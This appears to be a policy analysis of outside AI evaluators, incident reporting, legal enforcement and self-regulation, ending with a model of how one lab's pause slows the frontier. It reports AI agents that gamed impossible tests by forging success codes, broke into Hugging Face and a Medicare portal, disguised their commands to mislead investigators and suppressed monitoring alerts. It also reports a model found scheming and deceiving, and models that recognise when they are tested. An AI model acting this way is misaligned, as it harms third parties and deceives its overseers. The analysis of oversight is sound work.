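### Have outside findings delayed anything?

METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have all examined frontier models before release. No finding by any of them is publicly known to have delayed a training run or a release.

In 2025, Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, came closest to delaying a release. It found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said it had traced much of the problem to a flaw in training, which it had largely fixed before releasing the final model in May. The finding may have made the fix more urgent, but Anthropic did not say it had moved the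 release date.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had responded with technical fixes and better filters. An assessor that finds a fault the company can repair in days improves the product without delaying it much, which is also what the company would hope for. A lack of delays therefore doesn't mean the assessments were useless.

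METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before deployment in 2026. It also reviewed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight (downloadable) model. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 but has not attributed the delay to METR.

Many of METR's reviews came too late to affect a release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4, which customers had already been using for five months. The reviewers read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, but they had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and a developer could probably have gamed the process. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Such reviews can influence the next decision only if the company waits for them or remembers them.

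### METR's investigation at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, nine days after linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how those agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

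OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs, the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and how training had produced this behaviour.

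The investigators originally had two days and about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Allowing for some overlap, they received about 1,300 transcripts in total. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers.

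The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", a term in many of the messages, referred to a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had directed much of the work.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 30 to 40 percent of the test's tasks may have been impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents that got stuck on them looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove success. They believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the codes, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test apparently made no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

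The same belief led agents to tamper with the evidence that investigators would rely on. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while it was really running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. To check for missing evidence, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

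A more serious problem was that the investigators had to rely on AI to cover so much material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them and produce well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol had itself taken part in the attack, though it made up only about 5 percent of the agents involved. METR reports that the analysis agents made mistakes, sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

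OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future when making some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

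Critics objected that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while controlling its terms. They want companies to give a neutral body the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. METR also wants more access than it had. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation of an incident's causes would require running the models, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

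The investigation did not cause OpenAI's first halts, because the company had shut down the main model before the investigators arrived. It also could not show whether OpenAI was ready to resume, which depended on safeguards and repairs outside its scope. It did give the public a much more detailed account of the agents' behaviour than a company would normally release, and that account was credible partly because METR listed the gaps in it.

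### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for longer than an external auditor, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement without waiting for its rivals. He wanted evaluators to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step in making promises about the pace of AI development verifiable.

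Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing what was removed.

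These terms followed a dispute. According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, but Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

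Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators, and METR has the most freedom. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

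The first results came on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that, by its own account, was open to several interpretations. METR did publish a table showing readers which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

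Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If so, publishing the evidence might have sped up frontier development. But a company could use the same argument to hide evidence that its own research was moving dangerously fast, and outsiders cannot tell which passages deserved protection. An assessor could instead give the full report to a government body bound by confidentiality.

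OpenAI has made less visible progress on its promise to match Anthropic's commitment. Tom's Hardware noted in mid-October that the company had not yet presented a plan. Later that month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. The review was substantial, but it did not establish a permanent team. In November, Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would make their use depend less on each company's willingness.

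### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. In the United States, there are large differences between embedded evaluators and bank examiners.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
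|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who pays them | The regulator, largely from fees that banks must pay | METR, from donations |
| What they can see | All of the bank's books and records, by law | Most of what internal risk teams see, by agreement |
| What they can publish | Very little, since their findings are normally confidential | Their findings, subject to redactions |
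| What happens if they find a problem | The regulator can order changes, impose fines or remove executives | METR can tell the company and the public |

METR can say more in public than a bank examiner can, but it cannot compel Anthropic to do anything. The terms Anthropic has described do not let METR stop a training run or a release. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

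Legal powers don't guarantee a timely response either. The Federal Reserve's own review found that when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses, but their superiors had not forced it to fix them quickly enough.

The small number of evaluators is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive and hoped it would become standard. Both could be right, since a small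 team can find important problems without being able to rule out others.

Six people may be enough to judge the pace of development if they examine the right evidence. For example, they could check Anthropic's 14-day rule mainly from records of computing jobs, if the company gave them that task.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors, but it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to have their pollution audited each year, and each plant normally hired and paid its own auditor.

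The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The control group kept the old system. For the other group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had reported honestly. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful in the group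 with the new rules. This suggests that the old system encouraged dishonesty even among auditors who could do the job properly.

The trial shows that an audit system can produce mostly false reassurance for years, and that changing the auditors' incentives can change what the audited companies do. Because the trial changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements.

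The Gujarat trial differs from AI auditing in three ways. Engineers could measure emissions from the same chimney twice and compare the results with a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its developers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while AI has only a few frontier developers and few qualified assessors. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, so an honest report had consequences that a report to an AI company may not have.

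METR also differs from the Gujarat auditors in that it takes no fee, so central payment would change little for it. Random assignment could matter more, because METR still depends on companies for access. Its admission about the OpenAI investigation shows that it considers this dependence when it writes. If a public body assigned assessors, a company could not punish a critical report by choosing a gentler assessor next time.

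### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo and other assessors, which would benefit from wider access.

| Level | Time and access | What it could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models or training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
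| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, compute records and staff interviews | Careless practices and selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, decisions and detailed compute accounts | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
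| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if large investments began soon. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Even the higher estimates are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so a shortage of skilled people and reluctance to grant access are probably bigger obstacles than money.

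METR's work does not match any single level. Its investigation at OpenAI was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit but used far more internal evidence than AAL-1 requires. Its team at Anthropic has the continuing access that AAL-2 requires and meets the AAL-3 condition that the audited company not pay for the audit. But full AAL-3 access includes the models' architecture, which Anthropic does not let the team see.

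The levels matter for slowing development because a promise to pause is easy to break in secret. An AAL-2 auditor could read Anthropic's compute records and confirm that they show no large pretraining run before January. Only an AAL-3 auditor could say with much confidence that the records were complete. Rivals who suspected each other of cheating might not accept even that, which is why Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need AAL-4.

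### When the tests become too easy

Models are outgrowing capability tests, and giving evaluators more access doesn't solve this. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the estimated task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. This estimate works only if the model fails at enough of the longer tasks.

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 20 hours, and a model's odds of success halve each time the length of a task doubles. If the model completes 8 of 10 such tasks, its odds are 4 to 1, which implies a time horizon of 80 hours. If it completes 9, its odds are 9 to 1 and the horizon is 180 hours, so one extra success more than doubles the estimate. If it completes all 10, the test gives no upper limit for the horizon.

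METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it did not consider its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. A developer whose capability threshold is above 16 hours could not use these tasks to show that a model was still below the threshold. Writing harder tasks would help, but a task that takes an expert several weeks is expensive to create and check, and models may improve in the meantime.

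Behavioural tests have a related problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 2025, Apollo worked with OpenAI on training that cut covert rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. The trained model also recognised tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement. When Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. It did so so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

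Assessors can rely less on tests and more on evidence from inside the company, such as how much research AI systems do there and how often they break rules during real work. METR took this approach in its October assessment of Anthropic. This evidence comes from real use and does not run out as models improve, but the company owns it and can decide how much the public sees.

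## Public reporting and its enforcement

A published report can slow a company if readers can compare it with the company's promises, and if breaking a promise would hurt the company more than waiting would.

Suppose Alder promises not to use new models internally until its monitoring works, and its own report later shows that researchers used one for a month without monitoring. Some customers may switch to a competitor, and others may sue. A consumer regulator can treat the promise as false advertising. Employees who believed it may resign or talk to a journalist. If Alder's managers expect all this, they have a reason to wait until the monitoring works. Outsiders would rarely see any such delay, because it happens before there is anything to report.

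The mechanism fails if Alder leaves the month out of its report, if the promise is too vague to break, or if the penalty would hurt Alder less than the delay. Alder can also protect itself by promising less.

### What the reports contain

Most of these reports began as voluntary practice. California's SB 53 now requires some of them from the largest developers.

| Document | What it must contain | When it is due | Who checks it |
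|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Under SB 53, summaries of the company's catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part | By the day of release | Nobody before release; the state's attorney general can sue over false statements |
| Risk report | Under Anthropic's own policy, the risks from its models, including those in internal use, and its safeguards | Every few months | Outside reviewers such as METR, by agreement with Anthropic |
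| Incident report | Under SB 53, the date, a plain description, the reason the incident counts, and whether it involved internal use | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services receives it |

A system card describes one model at its release, which is usually too late to affect the model's training. Risk reports are more useful for judging the pace of development because they also cover models the company hasn't released. SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see them.

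The company writes all three documents, and it may have a lot to lose by reporting honestly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first scaling policy, said the policy created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

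### Late, missing and disputed reports

Several system cards have come out after the models they describe, so their companies did not treat publishing the card as a condition of release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card about six weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

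Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, describes a more recent case. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model. It then said it had done more tests, which it did not publish. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but Google has not confirmed this.

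Other disputes concern what a company's published documents mean. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity and acknowledged in its report that the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI said that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Mowshowitz and Adler found no ambiguity in the text. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

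In all these cases, publication let outsiders spot the problem. But it didn't delay the models, because they were already on sale and no independent body had the power to settle the disagreement before release.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measurement of company disclosure. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute it used for training. Some companies submitted information, and the researchers gathered the rest from public documents.

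| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM (the highest) | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI (joint lowest, with Midjourney) | 14 |

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall reflects new indicators and the addition of secretive companies such as xAI, so it overstates how much individual companies changed. The researchers suggest that the large developers disclose enough to avoid embarrassment but have little incentive to disclose more than their competitors. Companies were especially secretive about training data and compute, though OpenAI's publication of log-perplexity is a partial exception.

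### The Medicare portal

An incident report can slow a company by alerting others to a problem that its own staff have missed or underrated. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agents gained access.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. It then took 10 to 40 days to notify Australia, depending on when in August it found out. Faster reporting alone would therefore have removed less than half of the delay. If OpenAI had noticed at once and told the government within 15 days, Australia would have known by 3 July, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A government complaint at that point might have led OpenAI to stop the tests.

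SB 53 probably wouldn't have required such a report. The law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers theft of model weights that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that enters a health portal without hurting anyone may fit none of these categories. OpenAI has since published its own framework for disclosing incidents and promises to favour transparency even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

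Anthropic was also slow to report an incident involving a government. In *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, Aydogan (2026) reports that an Anthropic model in testing submitted a visa application through the US State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. Officials had processed none of the applications. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had set up that month, declared that all AI companies must report and repair such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for ignoring it.

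### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document is 308 words long, according to AI Central, a newsletter that criticised it. Most of it describes four layers of control.

| Layer | What each company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking | Which findings should stop the work |
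| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Whether the team can halt a training run |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | How much the auditor sees, and whether anyone publishes the findings |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and auditors, and ensure repairs | How quickly the company must make them |

Business Standard notes that the Accord does not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Adjei points out in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters* that each company will pick its own auditor and have its own board review the findings.

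The Accord's wording is weak too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries a critique by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories write that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator says any government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a sentence. The signatories use "will" only when they agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

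That reading gives too little weight to the end of the document. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the last sentence about the controls and audits says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this," whether or not the law requires it. The signatories are stating their own intentions, so a company that made no effort to find an auditor would have made a false statement to the public, though it could defend itself for a long time by saying it was still looking.

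AI Central argues that the Accord requires nothing new of its signatories because they all have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight already, and that it requires less than the companies had publicly demanded that month, when Amodei was calling for embedded evaluators and a slower pace. If so, the Accord won't delay any of them. It could even help them. The signatories write that it may make sense to turn these steps into law, and smaller competitors would then have to set up the same safety teams, evaluations and oversight from scratch. AI Central's claim that every signatory already has these measures is more convincing for Anthropic and OpenAI than for xAI, given xAI's record with its own framework.

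The Accord also has defenders, including Mark Zuckerberg, who called it a significant positive step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called it a positive step "in many ways" towards a standard for self-regulation. Londoño had earlier argued, in Cato's *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone*, that a voluntary testing framework the government kept private would do little for public trust. Publishing a commitment also matters legally, because a company can't mislead consumers with a promise they never see.

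### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), conduct is deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC can act against a company that falsely tells customers an independent auditor checks its controls, even if no law required the company to make that claim.

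The FTC has used this power in much the same way to enforce privacy policies, which companies also write themselves. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, a commentary on an earlier round of AI promises, counts hundreds of such cases, most of which ended in settlements. It argues that the FTC can enforce voluntary AI commitments too, but that they are no substitute for legislation.

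Breaking a settlement can be expensive. Facebook settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. The FTC can also make a company delete its models, as it did in 2021 with face recognition models that the photo company Everalbum had built with customers' pictures. A comparable order against a frontier developer could cause a substantial delay, but seven years passed between Facebook's settlement and its penalty, enough time for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

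Safety promises are also harder to enforce than privacy promises. "Robust" controls can mean almost anything, and the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Its willingness to act changes with the administration. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC had ordered the AI writing company Rytr to stop offering a service that generated customer reviews, but set the order aside after the Trump administration published its AI plan. The FTC found that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order would burden innovation.

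The current inquiry is at an early stage. On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations, which according to AI Central include METR. By late November, it had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

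California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order new practices and take away any profits from the old ones. Such an order could slow OpenAI's research directly if it restricted how the company tests models. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and points to the reports it has published since July.

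Those reports have also helped the state's case. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company whose disclosures are quoted in a lawsuit has a reason to publish less next time. Disclosing little is also risky, since the suit accuses OpenAI of obstruction. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts," other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) adds that Bonta's office wants details of at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

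Lighter penalties for companies that report their own mistakes can encourage candour. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* claims that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents. This might produce more reports, but the protection would have to exclude broken promises, or a company could avoid the consequences of breaking one by reporting it.

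### When promises become legal duties

Several laws make parts of companies' safety frameworks mandatory. Some of these laws could delay a model, while others could only require a company to explain its actions.

| Rule | What it requires | Could it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report at release; report serious incidents | Only if the company's own framework calls for a delay |
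| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Only on the same condition |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published framework, plus independent audits | Only on the same condition, though an audit could expose a missing safeguard |
| EU code of practice | Assess and report serious risks to the EU's AI Office | Yes, because signatories agree not to proceed while they judge the risk unacceptable |

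Under SB 53, a company violates the law if it breaks its own published framework. If Alder's framework requires a pause at some threshold and Alder keeps training anyway, the state can sue. But Alder may rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in early 2026, brings in that much in less than half an hour.

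Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to write weaker ones. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed scaling policy outside it. The framework sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic had followed its legally binding framework while it dropped its promise to pause from the scaling policy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right standards. Gallagher largely agrees, and proposes that an expert body write the standards under a regulator's oversight, as happens with American accounting rules.

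New York came closer to enacting a law that could stop a release. Its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban and made the act similar to SB 53.

The EU code is voluntary, but it sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they keep much of the discretion they have under their own frameworks. But unlike the American states, the European Commission can restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the market under the AI Act. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of annual sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

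The Commission has not yet used these powers against a frontier developer. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over the summer's break-ins. The Commission says it has so far only asked for information and is assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts some research, so the companies may argue that it doesn't cover models they were still testing. None of these rules limits the pace of development. That would take the kind of federal law that Amodei and others have proposed.

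### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies.

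King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care worked. They took the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government, weighted them by how harmful each chemical was, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business between 1987 and 1996. Members were not improving faster than non-members, and some results suggested they were improving more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size were also more likely to be members.

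King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of sanctions. In those years the association did not require outsiders to verify members' progress, did not publish each member's performance, and expelled nobody for falling short. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later estimated that members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable plants outside the programme. The association eventually made outside certification compulsory.

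The nuclear industry's programme had consequences for badly run plants from early on. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, visit each plant regularly and grade it. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO announced the grades at a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs. If these pressures failed, INPO could turn to a company's board or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government body that can close a plant.

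The clearest example is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and top executives soon left. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

Rees credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement in the 1980s, including a steep fall in emergency reactor shutdowns. But the government was tightening its own rules at the same time, and Rees relies mainly on interviews and case studies, which can't separate the two effects as cleanly as a comparison with non-members could. The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO needed the government's power behind it, since the owner changed course only after the Commission had closed the plant.

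INPO also kept its grades from the public, which made plant managers more willing to be frank with inspectors. Its success depended less on publishing the results than on giving them to people who could punish poor ones. The White House Accord resembles early Responsible Care more than INPO, although it adds an outside auditor. An AI version of INPO would need auditors who reported to rival chief executives, insurers or a regulator as well as to the company's own board.

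AI companies would be harder to discipline this way than nuclear operators were, because a frontier developer's customers can switch to a competitor's model the same day. When Peach Bottom closed, its owner had to buy replacement electricity, but its customers couldn't move to another supplier because most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies. AI companies do share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them.

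## How far one company's delay slows the industry

When an AI company pauses work, its customers can switch to a competitor and its competitors can keep training. The pause may therefore delay the frontier much less than it delays the company. A simple model shows how much less, and which facts the answer depends on.

### From company delay to frontier delay

Suppose a company stops part of its work for *D* weeks. A share *c* of its normal progress continues, for example through small research runs or work on existing models. After restarting, the company may also regain *r* weeks, perhaps because it used the wait to design a better training run. Its company delay in weeks is

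*d* = *D*(1 − *c*) − *r*.

Suppose also that the next developer is *L* weeks behind the company at each level of capability, and that this rival's pace doesn't change. The frontier delay is then the smaller of *d* and *L*. If *d* is smaller, the company still reaches each level first, *d* weeks late. If *L* is smaller, the rival gets there first, *L* weeks after the company would have without its delay. If the company doesn't lead, the frontier delay is zero.

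A six-week stop, the minimum length of Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run, would delay a company by 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 weeks if a quarter of its progress continued and it made up none of the lost progress afterwards. If the company had a two-week lead, the frontier would be delayed by 2 weeks and the company would end up 2.5 weeks behind its rival. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), close to the recent pace, 4.5 weeks of progress is about 1.3 points and 2 weeks is about 0.6.

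In this example, the company's lead matters more than the other assumptions. If half of the company's progress continued during the stop instead of a quarter, the company's delay would fall to 3 weeks, but the frontier delay would still be 2 weeks. Doubling the stop to 12 weeks would leave the company 7 weeks behind without changing the frontier delay. But with a six-week lead, the original stop would delay the frontier by the full 4.5 weeks.

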